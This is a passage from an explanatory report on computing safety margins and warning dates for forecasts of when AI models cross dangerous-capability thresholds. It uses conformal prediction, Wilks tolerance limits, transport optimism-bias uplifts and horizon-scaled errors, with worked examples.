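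| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years |

RE-Bench is more relevant to dangerous capabilities than an ordinary benchmark because it tests machine-learning research, which Google DeepMind's safety framework treats as an area of risk. The mathematics forecast has the largest error. Its median of 2054 mostly reflects the lack of a trend for the researchers to extrapolate.

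### Who was late and who was not

These forecasts tended to predict capabilities later than they arrived, but not all did. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress, as what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and eighteen. Events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, so a developer that had planned around it would have expected capabilities too early.

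An older tournament gives a similar ranking. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in 2022 gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave 2.3% to one of these outcomes, a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the forecasters expected far too much progress in green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

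Some forecasts of AI progress were about right. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results landed at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. Metaculus did slightly better. Even in 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected too much progress on one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Of 69 predictions that the yearly State of AI Report made between 2018 and 2025, a third were outright misses. When the prediction is that something will happen within a year, a miss means the forecaster expected it too soon.

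Forecasts made with later information can also have larger errors. The AI Digest respondents were right about FrontierMath to within a month. Todd made his forecast at least half a year later and was more bullish than most people on his panel, but his forecast was still a year too late. He had hedged between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024. Such a change of pace is also a reason to doubt that past errors predict future ones.

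Forecasters often seem to predict models' test results too late, particularly if they are generalists, and may predict what people achieve with a model in the physical world too early. Revenue is an exception, since the AI Digest respondents expected $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Errors differ too much between groups for a developer to use another group's margin. A plain trend line is a reasonable alternative to a panel, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat one and even their combined forecasts showed no clear advantage. The institute adds that slow-moving questions helped the trend line, which makes this weaker evidence for AI.

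### Thresholds that nobody has crossed yet

Suppose a developer had forecast three crossings for January 2027, and they occur in January 2026, January 2027 and January 2028. The forecasts' lateness is then 12, 0 and −12 months, but in December 2026 the developer knows only the first outcome. A record of only completed crossings includes early arrivals first, so it overstates how late the forecasts are and makes the margin too long. Such a record would omit the forecast of a 27% success rate in the laboratory trial, for example.

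Scoring forecasts only after their forecast dates have passed causes the opposite problem and makes the margin too short. The virology forecast would stay out of the record until the 2030s, even though it is already known to have been years too late. A developer can avoid both mistakes by including every forecast made before a chosen day, whatever happened afterwards, and marking those whose thresholds have not been crossed as "not crossed by" the date of the last test. Statisticians have methods for handling such incomplete entries.

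### Crossings that appear only at a test

Detecting a capability late makes the margin too short, and this may have affected the Cybench entry. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 89% on Cybench, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in February 2026. Some version of the newer model may have passed 90% at any time in between, so the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was between ten and thirteen months late. A cautious developer records both figures and uses thirteen months to set the margin.

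The gap can be much longer if the test does not exist yet. Cai (2025) points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that GPT-4o matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. That is a lower bar than matching the best team, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, eleven months before the comparison with o3. Forecasters can date such a crossing only by running the new test on old models.

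Tests can also become too easy to be useful. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that they could no longer help rule out the next level of autonomy, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). If a model crosses that level before anyone has built harder tests, the record will have no reliable date for the crossing.

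Developers tend to test more often as they approach a threshold. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of Google's critical levels, but was so much better at cyber tasks than its predecessors that the company planned more frequent tests. Entries made when tests are more frequent will have smaller dating errors than older ones. The developer should record the interval between tests for each entry so that it can correct the older ones by more.

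### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, agent software or more computing power. If testers do too little elicitation, a model that has crossed the threshold fails the test, and the developer records the crossing only when a stronger model passes without further elicitation. This delay makes the forecast look less late than it was, so the safety margin is too small.

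Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with the best public agent software and in January 2028 with their own simple version. If a developer had forecast March 2026 but tested its models only with the simple version, and the later date was right for that version, it would record a lateness of −22 months even if the forecast was nearly perfect for the best public software. On Cybench the two dates were only six months apart, probably because few people had yet tried hard to raise scores on it, so a small gap may mean that better methods have not been found yet.

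Comparing a forecast based on weakly elicited scores with a strongly elicited result produces the opposite error. The January 2028 forecast would look 21 months late against the crossing in April 2026, and nearly all of that gap would come from the change in agent software. This may explain some of the lateness on RE-Bench, since METR had put little effort into elicitation when it collected the scores behind the forecast. A margin based on such errors would be too long for a developer that uses the same strong elicitation methods throughout.

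The best remedy is to keep old models and retest them with current tools. If an older model now passes, the developer changes the recorded crossing date to that model's date. Better elicitation can only move a crossing earlier, so each forecast was at least as late as the record shows, except where a model passed because it had seen the answers in training. Even after retesting, the developer can't tell what an attacker would have achieved with a method that nobody has found.

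### Benchmarks just out of reach

People write benchmarks, and forecasting questions about them, near the limit of what models can do, because a test is useless if every model passes it or if none will for twenty years. The public record therefore contains many thresholds that were a year or two away when they were set.

A forecast can't be late by more months than it looks ahead, because the threshold has to be crossed after the forecast is made, so short-range forecasts can't be very late. The AI Digest survey looked one year ahead, so none of its forecasts could be more than about twelve months late, however badly the respondents understood AI. A margin based on one-year forecasts would probably be too short for a developer that has to forecast two and a half years ahead.

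Selection can also make forecasters seem to underestimate progress. Few people have worked on a new benchmark, so scores on it may rise quickly once people start. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities, and a year after the forecasts the best score had risen from 6.9% to 50.3%. Lists of things that AI supposedly can't do have the same bias. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten predictions about what AI would probably fail to do that year. One, made with 80% confidence, was that no model would play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. By June, Claude Fable seemed to have done it.

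This rapid early progress may be less common for a hazardous capability that no company is trying to improve, in which case a margin based on popular new benchmarks would be too long at the same forecast horizon. For thresholds several years away, the limit on how large short-range errors can be is likely to matter more, so the margin would be too short overall. The developer can reduce both problems by listing its thresholds before it looks at the results and keeping those where progress turns out to be slow.

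### Many crossings by one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, described a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) reported that the model led the best competitor on 17 of 18 published comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points. If a developer had a forecast for each of those 18 benchmarks and Mythos Preview crossed all the thresholds, the developer would record 18 errors from a single surprise.

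The standard correction for clustered data estimates the number of independent observations equivalent to a group of correlated ones. If n errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, this effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Effective number from 18 crossings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

The formula strictly applies to averages, so it is only a guide for setting a margin. Nobody has measured the correlation for lateness, but it is probably high. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that a single measure of general ability accounts for around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores between models.

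Clustering can reduce coverage drastically. With 18 exchangeable errors, a margin equal to the largest has a coverage of 18 in 19, or about 95%. If the 18 errors are really one error repeated, the next model's lateness is as likely to be above it as below it, so the coverage is 50%. A developer who ignores clustering will usually set a margin too short for the coverage claimed, even though clustering doesn't make the errors themselves larger or smaller.

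It is easy to make the same mistake with large surveys. The 68 people who forecast the date of the virology match count as one entry, because they were all forecasting the same event. Errors for different models can also share a cause. Most of the recent errors here come from 2025 and 2026, when the whole industry was moving faster than the older trend, so a strict count might treat that period as only a few observations.

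The only public forecasts of hazardous capabilities in months are those for the virology test, Cybench and the laboratory trial. Nobody is known to have reached the 27% level in the laboratory trial. Even if all three forecasts were complete, independent and comparable, their three errors would support at most 75% coverage, with a margin of at least 56 months.

A developer with so few entries may want to add more by asking an AI model to "forecast" past crossings, which could produce hundreds in an afternoon. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters. Dominus (2026) disputes part of this in *The copier line*, having found no forecaster on the institute's leaderboard that reliably beat the market prices it started from. However well the model forecasts, its training data may include the outcomes, which would make its errors too small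 and the margin too short.

### A checklist for the error record

A developer can use a forecast in its error record if it can confirm each of these points:

- Someone recorded the forecast, with its date, before anyone involved could have known the outcome. For an AI forecaster, this includes anything in its training data.
- The forecast came from the same frozen method that the developer will use for the next one, and looked about as far ahead.
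- The forecast gives a median crossing date, or a median score that converts into one. A bare probability with a deadline shows at most the direction of the error.
- The threshold has a fixed pass mark, and the forecast and the tests assume the same level of elicitation.
- The entry says whose model counts and which date counts, such as the end of training.
- The entry gives the last test that models failed and the first that one passed. The developer uses the earlier date unless it can narrow the gap.
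- The developer has retested older models with current tools, and has checked that the model which passed had not seen the answers.
- The forecast was on a list that the developer drew up before looking at outcomes. Thresholds that nobody has crossed stay on the list, with the date of the last check.
- The entry names the model that crossed and the survey or panel behind the forecast. Crossings by one model count as one observation unless the developer can show that their errors are independent.

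## Computing a margin from past errors

Split conformal prediction uses one of the past errors as the margin, and a simple formula determines which one.

### The rule

A developer with n past latenesses and a chosen miss rate α takes four steps:

1. Sort the latenesses from smallest to largest.
2. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. Use the lateness at rank k as the margin. If k is larger than n, no finite margin has the required coverage.
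4. Subtract the margin from the new forecast crossing date to get the warning date.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method, which works with any score that rises as a prediction gets worse. Here the score is the lateness. "Split" means that the errors used to compute the margin come from data that wasn't used to build the forecasting method. The data are kept separate because any method looks better on data it was fitted to. A developer that froze its method and recorded each forecast before the outcome has already met this condition.

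Suppose the record contains these 19 latenesses, in months (invented figures):

−6, −4, −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17, 20, 26

For 90% coverage, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th number is 20 months. In December 2026, the developer forecasts that a model will cross the threshold in December 2028, 24 months ahead.

| Coverage | Rank | Margin | Warning date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 14 months | October 2027, in 10 months |
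| 90% | 18 | 20 months | April 2027, in 4 months |
| 95% | 19 | 26 months | October 2026, 2 months ago |
| 99% | 20 | None | None |

At 90% coverage, a developer that needs four months to prepare safeguards has to start immediately. One that needs 20 months, the time Anthropic spent on its ASL-3 safeguards, should have started in August 2025.

The 95% warning date has already passed, so the safeguards should be ready now. If no model has crossed the threshold yet, safeguards finished today would still be in time. The 26-month error must have come from a forecast that looked at least 26 months ahead, which is further than the new forecast does. A better margin would depend on the forecast's horizon.

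### Why the rule works

Suppose that the n old latenesses and the new forecast's lateness, which nobody knows yet, are exchangeable and that no two are equal. If we rank all n + 1 together, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that its rank is k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1).

The margin is the k-th smallest of the old latenesses. If the new lateness has rank k or lower, at most k − 1 old ones are smaller than it. The k-th smallest old one must then be larger, so the margin is long enough. If the new lateness has a rank above k, at least k old ones are smaller, including the one used as the margin, so the margin is too short. Therefore:

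P(new lateness ≤ margin) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, or less than five percentage points with 19 errors.

Latenesses measured in whole months will often tie. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025), a paper on financial risk, breaks ties at random in its proof, which makes every rank equally likely again. A margin covers a new lateness equal to it, so ties can raise the coverage but never lower it.

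In the earlier five-error example, the percentage calculated from the past errors was 80%, but the true one was 67%. The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for this gap, and it matters less when the record is longer.

A constant bias in the forecasts doesn't change the warning date, because it moves the forecast and the margin by the same amount. Erratic forecasts are a bigger problem, because a few very late ones lengthen the margin for all the others.

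### Entries without an exact lateness

Some entries in a record have no exact lateness, because nobody has crossed the threshold yet or because the date of the crossing is uncertain. For these, the developer can enter the largest lateness still possible. Raising some numbers in a list can't lower the number at any rank, so the margin has at least the coverage it would have had with the true values.

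Suppose the forecast with a lateness of 3 months is still open. The forecast date was March 2028, and the best models still failed the test in December 2026, so its lateness can't exceed 15 months. Replacing 3 with 15 raises the 80% margin from 14 months to 15 and leaves the 90% and 95% margins unchanged.

If a crossing is known only to have happened by a certain date, the most a forecast can be late is the time between the day it was made and the date it predicted. This limit fails if a model had already crossed the threshold when the forecaster answered, which can happen when nobody has run the test. If the developer can't rule that out, it should enter the lateness as infinite. At 95% coverage, one infinite entry among the 19 would make the margin infinite.

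### Why subtracting the average error is not enough

The 19 past forecasts were 7 months too late on average. A developer could therefore move its forecast 7 months earlier, from December 2028 to May 2028. This removes the bias, since the past forecasts would have been right on average with the same shift.

However, eight of the 19 past crossings would still have come before the corrected date, because their forecasts were 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17, 20 and 26 months too late. That is a miss rate of 42%. On average, those crossings would have come 7.6 months before the safeguards were ready.

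A mean correction makes sense when errors in one direction offset errors in the other, as they do in a budget that covers many projects. Early safeguards don't offset late ones in this way. If a developer finishes its biology safeguards a year early, it is still unprotected against a cyber capability that arrives a year before the cyber safeguards are ready.

### How many errors the developer needs

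The margin is finite only if k is at most n, which requires n to be at least 1/α − 1. The minimum is 9 errors for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. If a developer could add four usable crossings a year, it would reach 19 in just under five years and 99 in about 25. By then the oldest errors would probably be of little use for predicting the next one.

When the record is the minimum size, the margin equals the largest error, so it depends on a single entry. If the 26-month error had been 40 months, the 95% margin would have been 40 months, while the 90% margin would have stayed at 20 months. A developer should therefore check its largest errors most carefully.

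The developer can get a finite 99% margin from 19 errors by assuming that they follow a bell curve. The standard formula for predicting one new value then gives margins of about 18 months at 90% coverage, 22 at 95% and 29 at 99%. But 19 errors provide little evidence about the most extreme 1% of cases. The largest error is 19 months above the mean and the smallest is only 13 below it, so large early arrivals may be more common than a bell curve allows. The conformal rule gives no finite margin at 99% because 19 errors are too few to support one.

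### Coverage is an average over possible records

The 95% figure is an average over many possible records, so a margin computed from one particular record can cover more or less than 95% of new errors. If many developers each drew 19 errors from the same distribution, some would draw only small errors and get short margins, while others would draw a very large error and get long ones. Their coverage would average 95%, but it would be lower than that for the developers with short margins.

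A margin set at the largest of 19 past errors can be too small if the record is unlucky. Its true coverage is below 90% only if all 19 errors are smaller than the 90th percentile of lateness across all forecasts. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The chance that true coverage is below 80% is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%.

For other ranks, true coverage follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vovk. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail gives the probability of an unlucky record that leads to low coverage. A longer record makes very low coverage less likely. With 99 errors and a 95% margin, the chance that true coverage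 is below 90% falls to about 2.5%.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 past errors, which would typically keep the true coverage of a 90% margin between 88% and 92%. Collecting that many is easy in image classification but impossible for crossings of hazardous thresholds. If the developer's 19 past errors are small, it also can't tell from them whether its forecasts are good or the errors were small by chance.

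These calculations assume that the errors are independent, not just exchangeable. If errors tend to rise and fall together, unlucky records are more common than calculated.

Coverage is also an average across different kinds of forecast. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right about a group making up 90% of a population and always wrong about the group making up the other 10%, which has 90% coverage overall. Similarly, a record made up mostly of cyber forecasts could produce a margin that is usually long enough for cyber but usually too short for biology. The developer could keep a separate record for each field, but each record would need its own 9 or 19 errors.

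### Using one margin for several forecasts

A developer that tracks thresholds in biology, cyber attack and AI research may want to know the chance that all three safeguards will be ready in time. The 26-month margin is long enough for all three forecasts only if the largest of the 22 errors, 19 old and three new, is an old one. If all 22 are exchangeable, the chance of that is 19/22, or 86%. For ten new forecasts, it is 19/29, or 66%.

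*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a batch of new predictions. If a developer uses its largest past error as the margin, it needs 57 past errors for a 95% chance of being ready for all three crossings, since 57/(57 + 3) is 95%.

### Wilks's tolerance limits

A rule that works on average can still give too small a margin if the record of past errors is unlucky. A regulator may want to limit that risk, and can do so with tolerance limits, which the statistician Samuel Wilks developed in the early 1940s. These limits have both a coverage level and a confidence level. At 95% coverage and 95% confidence, the procedure gives a margin whose true coverage is at least 95% for at least 95% of possible records.

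The derivation uses the same reasoning as the 13.5% figure. When the margin is the largest of n independent errors, its true coverage is below 95% only if all n errors fall below the value that 95% of forecasts stay under. The chance of that is 0.95ⁿ. The developer needs this to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

It therefore needs 59 errors. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the sample sizes for other combinations, which are about three times those for the average guarantee.

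| Coverage | Errors needed for coverage on average | Errors needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

A tester also needs 299 failed trials before concluding that a model's success rate is below 1%, because the calculation is the same.

A developer with only 19 errors can still calculate the coverage of its longest margin, 26 months, under the stricter guarantee. Solving p¹⁹ = 0.05 gives p = 0.854, so it can claim 85% coverage at 95% confidence. It could publish that figure next to the 95% average coverage, and a regulator would probably find both more informative than either alone.

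### How nuclear engineers use these limits

Nuclear engineers have used Wilks's method for decades to show that reactors would survive certain accidents, such as a large pipe breaking and the reactor losing its coolant. Among other conditions, analysts must show that the metal cladding around the fuel has at least a 95% probability of staying at or below 1,200 °C (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*).

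Nuclear engineers can't break a reactor pipe to test its safety, so they simulate the accident. They don't know the exact value of many inputs, such as how well heat passes from the fuel to the water, so for each run they draw these values at random from plausible ranges. If the highest cladding temperature in 59 runs is below the limit, they can claim 95% coverage at 95% confidence. The German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced this method, known as Wilks' formula, to the field in the early 1990s. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (2019), it became popular because it is simple and fits established regulation.

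A limit set with this confidence tends to be too high. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the method on a standard bell curve, where the true 95% point is 1.645. The largest of 59 values gave an estimate of 2.31, about 41% too high. With 153 values, the engineer can use the fourth largest under the formula, which gave an estimate of 1.99, or 21% too high. They recommended 153 runs for their laboratory's safety analyses, partly because the results are more repeatable.

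Critics have focused more on the lack of repeatability. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* objects that an engineer who repeats the procedure can easily get a higher limit. The chance is one in two, because the highest of the 118 runs in the original and repeat batches is equally likely to be in either batch. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) replaces the reactor simulation with random numbers and shows that the maximum can vary considerably between batches.

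The method is still valid because its guarantee already allows for this variation, but the variation can be abused. Suppose a reactor's true chance of staying below the limit is just under 95%. A single batch of 59 runs will pass the reactor about 5% of the time. An engineer who runs ten batches and reports only the best has a 39% chance of passing it. A developer does much the same thing if it calculates margins from several versions of its error record and keeps the shortest.

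More computing power has made the problem easier for engineers. *Rank statistics and bootstrap* explains that the practice of using few runs dates from the 1990s, when each run was expensive, and proposes using several hundred. Forecasters of AI capabilities can't use more computing power to produce more crossings.

Forecasters do have one advantage over the nuclear engineer. Their error record compares forecasts with what actually happened, so it includes the faults of the forecasting method. The engineer's 59 simulations are independent because the engineer draws the inputs at random, but they share any mistakes in the computer model, so the nuclear calculation depends on that model being right. A margin on a crossing date doesn't depend on a simulation, but it has to assume that the real outcomes it uses are exchangeable.

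### Optimism-bias uplifts in British transport

Since 2004, British transport planners have used reference-class forecasting to set margins from past errors. They find a group of similar past projects, look at how far costs exceeded the estimates, and raise the new estimate accordingly. The method draws on research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people underestimate costs and completion times because they pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out.

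Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, calculated the uplifts for the Department for Transport from 252 projects in Europe and North America. The planner chooses an acceptable risk of exceeding the budget and looks up the uplift for that risk.

| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift for 50% risk | Uplift for 20% risk | Uplift for 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
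| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

If planners estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million and accept a 20% risk of going over budget, they budget £132 million. This is the conformal rule without the "+ 1", and the omission makes little difference with this many projects. For the 34 bridges and tunnels, the 31st smallest overrun is the first that at least 90% of past projects stayed within. It would cover a new exchangeable project with a probability of 31/35, or 89%.

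Delays are closer to errors in crossing dates, but Flyvbjerg had too little data to calculate uplifts for them. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) calculated them from a much larger international database. The figures below show how much longer projects took than planned, as a percentage of the planned time.

| Type of project | Past projects | Mean delay | Median delay | Delay that 80% stayed within |
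|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 340 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Rail | 133 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 28% | 0% | 58% |

The typical IT project finished on time, but one in five took more than 50% longer than planned. The typical project alone would suggest that IT planners need no margin. Errors in forecasts of AI capabilities could follow a similar pattern, with many near zero and a few of several years.

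However, the department's uplifts are a poor model for setting warning dates. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) recommends adding 30% to the cost of a rail project at the last planning stage. That is the mean overrun in the 2020 report, which found that a 60% uplift was needed to stay within budget 80% of the time. The mean is reasonable for comparing the costs and benefits of many schemes, which is the department's purpose. It also excludes the most extreme 5% of projects at each end so that a few disasters don't distort it, but a developer setting a warning date is mainly concerned with extreme errors like these. For setting aside contingency funds, the department refers planners to separate risk estimates, such as the cost that a project has an 80% chance of staying within.

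Transport researchers' rules of thumb for how many past projects are enough are close to the conformal minimums of 9 and 19 errors. Flyvbjerg asked for at least ten projects, and Oxford Global Projects considers a sample of fewer than 20 too small.

Even a large record can be biased. Flyvbjerg concluded that his uplifts were probably too low, because managers of badly run projects have reasons to withhold their figures or choose flattering ones. AI companies have similar reasons not to publish forecasts that proved wrong, so a regulator that builds its record from voluntary disclosures will probably set margins that are too short.

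Planners often argue that their project should get a smaller uplift because they now manage risk better. Flyvbjerg advised accepting this only with firm evidence, usually from completed projects, since overruns had stayed high for 70 years. AI developers will probably make the same argument whenever they improve their forecasting. Under the conformal rule, an improved method needs its own error record before the developer can use a shorter margin. The developer could build that record by backtesting the method on old crossings, with the same precautions against hindsight as for any other entry.

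Some transport forecasts were deliberately too low because their promoters wanted approval. A margin computed from past errors corrects for this bias only if the bias stays the same. Suppose a developer's past forecasts were honest, but it now faces pressure to release a model and names a crossing date six months later than its method implies. The margin computed from its honest forecasts will be six months too short. Flyvbjerg recommended independent appraisal of project estimates, and a developer could have someone outside the product team run the frozen method and record the date.

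## Margins that grow with the forecast horizon

A fixed margin in months tends to be too long for near thresholds and too short for distant ones, because forecasts further into the future usually have larger errors. For instance, the 19 invented errors gave a 95% margin of 26 months for a crossing only 24 months away.

### How a wrong growth rate adds up

If a capability measure doubles every d months, it takes d × log₂ K months to grow K-fold, because K-fold growth is log₂ K doublings. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of f months and the true one is a months, then:

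lateness = (f − a) × log₂ K

Suppose the forecaster assumes 7 months and the truth is 4. Every doubling then adds three months to the lateness.

| Distance to threshold | Doublings | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 14 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 16 times | 4 | 28 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 64 times | 6 | 42 months | 24 months | 18 months |

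A threshold at 4 times the current capability level would need a 6-month margin, and one at 64 times would need 18 months, so a fixed 12-month margin would be too long for the first and too short for the second.

Real estimates of doubling times differ by about this much. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon, which is unrelated to the forecast horizon. METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar measure for cyber tasks, with an 80% success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling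 every six months, safety researchers find* reports estimates by the firm Lyptus Research of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

The table shows how late a forecast would be for a threshold 16 times the current level if the forecaster assumed the slower rate but the faster one held.

| Estimate | Slower doubling time | Faster doubling time | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks | 196 days | 131 days | 8.5 months |
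| AISI, cyber tasks | 8 months | 4.7 months | 13.2 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber attack tasks | 9.8 months | 5.7 months | 16.4 months |

Even the faster rates may underestimate progress. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends implied, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The choice of test tasks also affects the estimate. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For a threshold at 16 times the current level, which is four doublings away, this change moves the forecast about four and a half months earlier.

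Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the growth rate over the easier range could predict that models will reach longer horizons sooner than they actually do.

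### Ranking ratios instead of months

If the growth rate is the forecaster's only mistake, the forecast wait divided by the actual wait is the same at every distance. In the 7-month example, 14/8, 28/16 and 42/24 all equal 1.75. The simplest remedy is therefore to rank these ratios instead of the latenesses:

1. For each past forecast, divide the forecast wait by the actual wait, counting both from the day of the forecast.
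2. Sort the ratios and take the one at rank k, using the same formula for k as before. Call it r.
3. Divide the new forecast wait by r to get the wait until the warning date.

The margin is the forecast wait multiplied by (1 − 1/r). A crossing comes before the warning date only if the new ratio is larger than r, so the ranking argument from split conformal prediction still applies.

Suppose a developer has these nine past forecasts (invented figures).

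| Forecast wait (months) | Actual wait (months) | Lateness (months) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 1.43 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 15 | −3 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 11 | 7 | 1.64 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 2.00 |

With nine entries, 90% coverage requires using the largest value, which is 15 months for a fixed margin or 2 for a ratio. If the crossing is forecast for six months from now, the fixed margin puts the warning date nine months in the past, while the ratio puts it three months from now. If the crossing is forecast for 48 months from now, the ratio gives the longer margin, 24 months instead of 15.

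### When errors are not proportional to the wait

A short actual wait can inflate the ratio of predicted to actual wait. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the best model could do software tasks of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. With steady growth, models would have reached 12 hours in late July, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early February. The forecast was late by just under six months, but the predicted wait was about nine times the actual wait.

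If we used that ratio to set the margin, a threshold forecast to be crossed in two years would have a warning date less than three months away. The measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

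A developer can reduce the effect of short waits by adding a constant, such as six months, to every forecast wait. The developer divides each lateness by the adjusted wait, ranks the results, and multiplies the chosen one by the adjusted wait for the new forecast. If Cotra's forecast set the margin, a crossing forecast to happen in two years would get a margin of 14 months instead of 21. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) reports that a similar constant considerably improved results in its experiments with scaled errors.

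The constant also makes sense because some errors don't grow with the forecast horizon. If a forecaster thinks today's models are half as capable as they are, the forecast is one doubling time late whether the threshold is near or far.

Forecasts of other technologies offer some evidence on how fast errors grow. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data available at each date. Their model assumes that costs follow a trend with random shocks that accumulate from year to year. After they rescaled the errors using this model, the errors followed roughly the same distribution across technologies and horizons.

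*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses a simple version of the scaling, with error variance proportional to τ + τ²/m. Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. With five years of data, the typical error four years ahead is about 2.4 times the error one year ahead, whereas under the ratio method it would be four times as large.

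A developer can apply this scaling by dividing each lateness by √(τ + τ²/m), ranking the results, and multiplying the chosen result by the same expression recalculated for the new forecast. The table compares the three kinds of margin for the nine past forecasts, at 90% coverage with m = 5.

| New forecast wait | Fixed margin | Ratio margin | Margin from √(τ + τ²/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 months | 3 months | 5.7 months |
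| 24 months | 15 months | 12 months | 13.0 months |
| 48 months | 15 months | 24 months | 20.8 months |

The methods nearly agree at 24 months because the record contains forecasts of about that length. None of the nine forecasts extends beyond 30 months, so the margins for 48 months depend on how the developer assumes errors grow. Farmer and Lafond's evidence supports any choice only indirectly, because it concerns errors in forecasts of costs, not dates, and most of the technologies they studied improved far more slowly than AI. The developer should fix the scaling, like the forecasting method, before looking at the errors.

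### Fitting a margin with quantile regression

With more data, a developer can estimate how the margin should grow. Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share of outcomes should fall below. It does this by minimising the pinball loss, which penalises errors on one side more heavily than on the other. For 90% coverage, the loss for one past forecast is:

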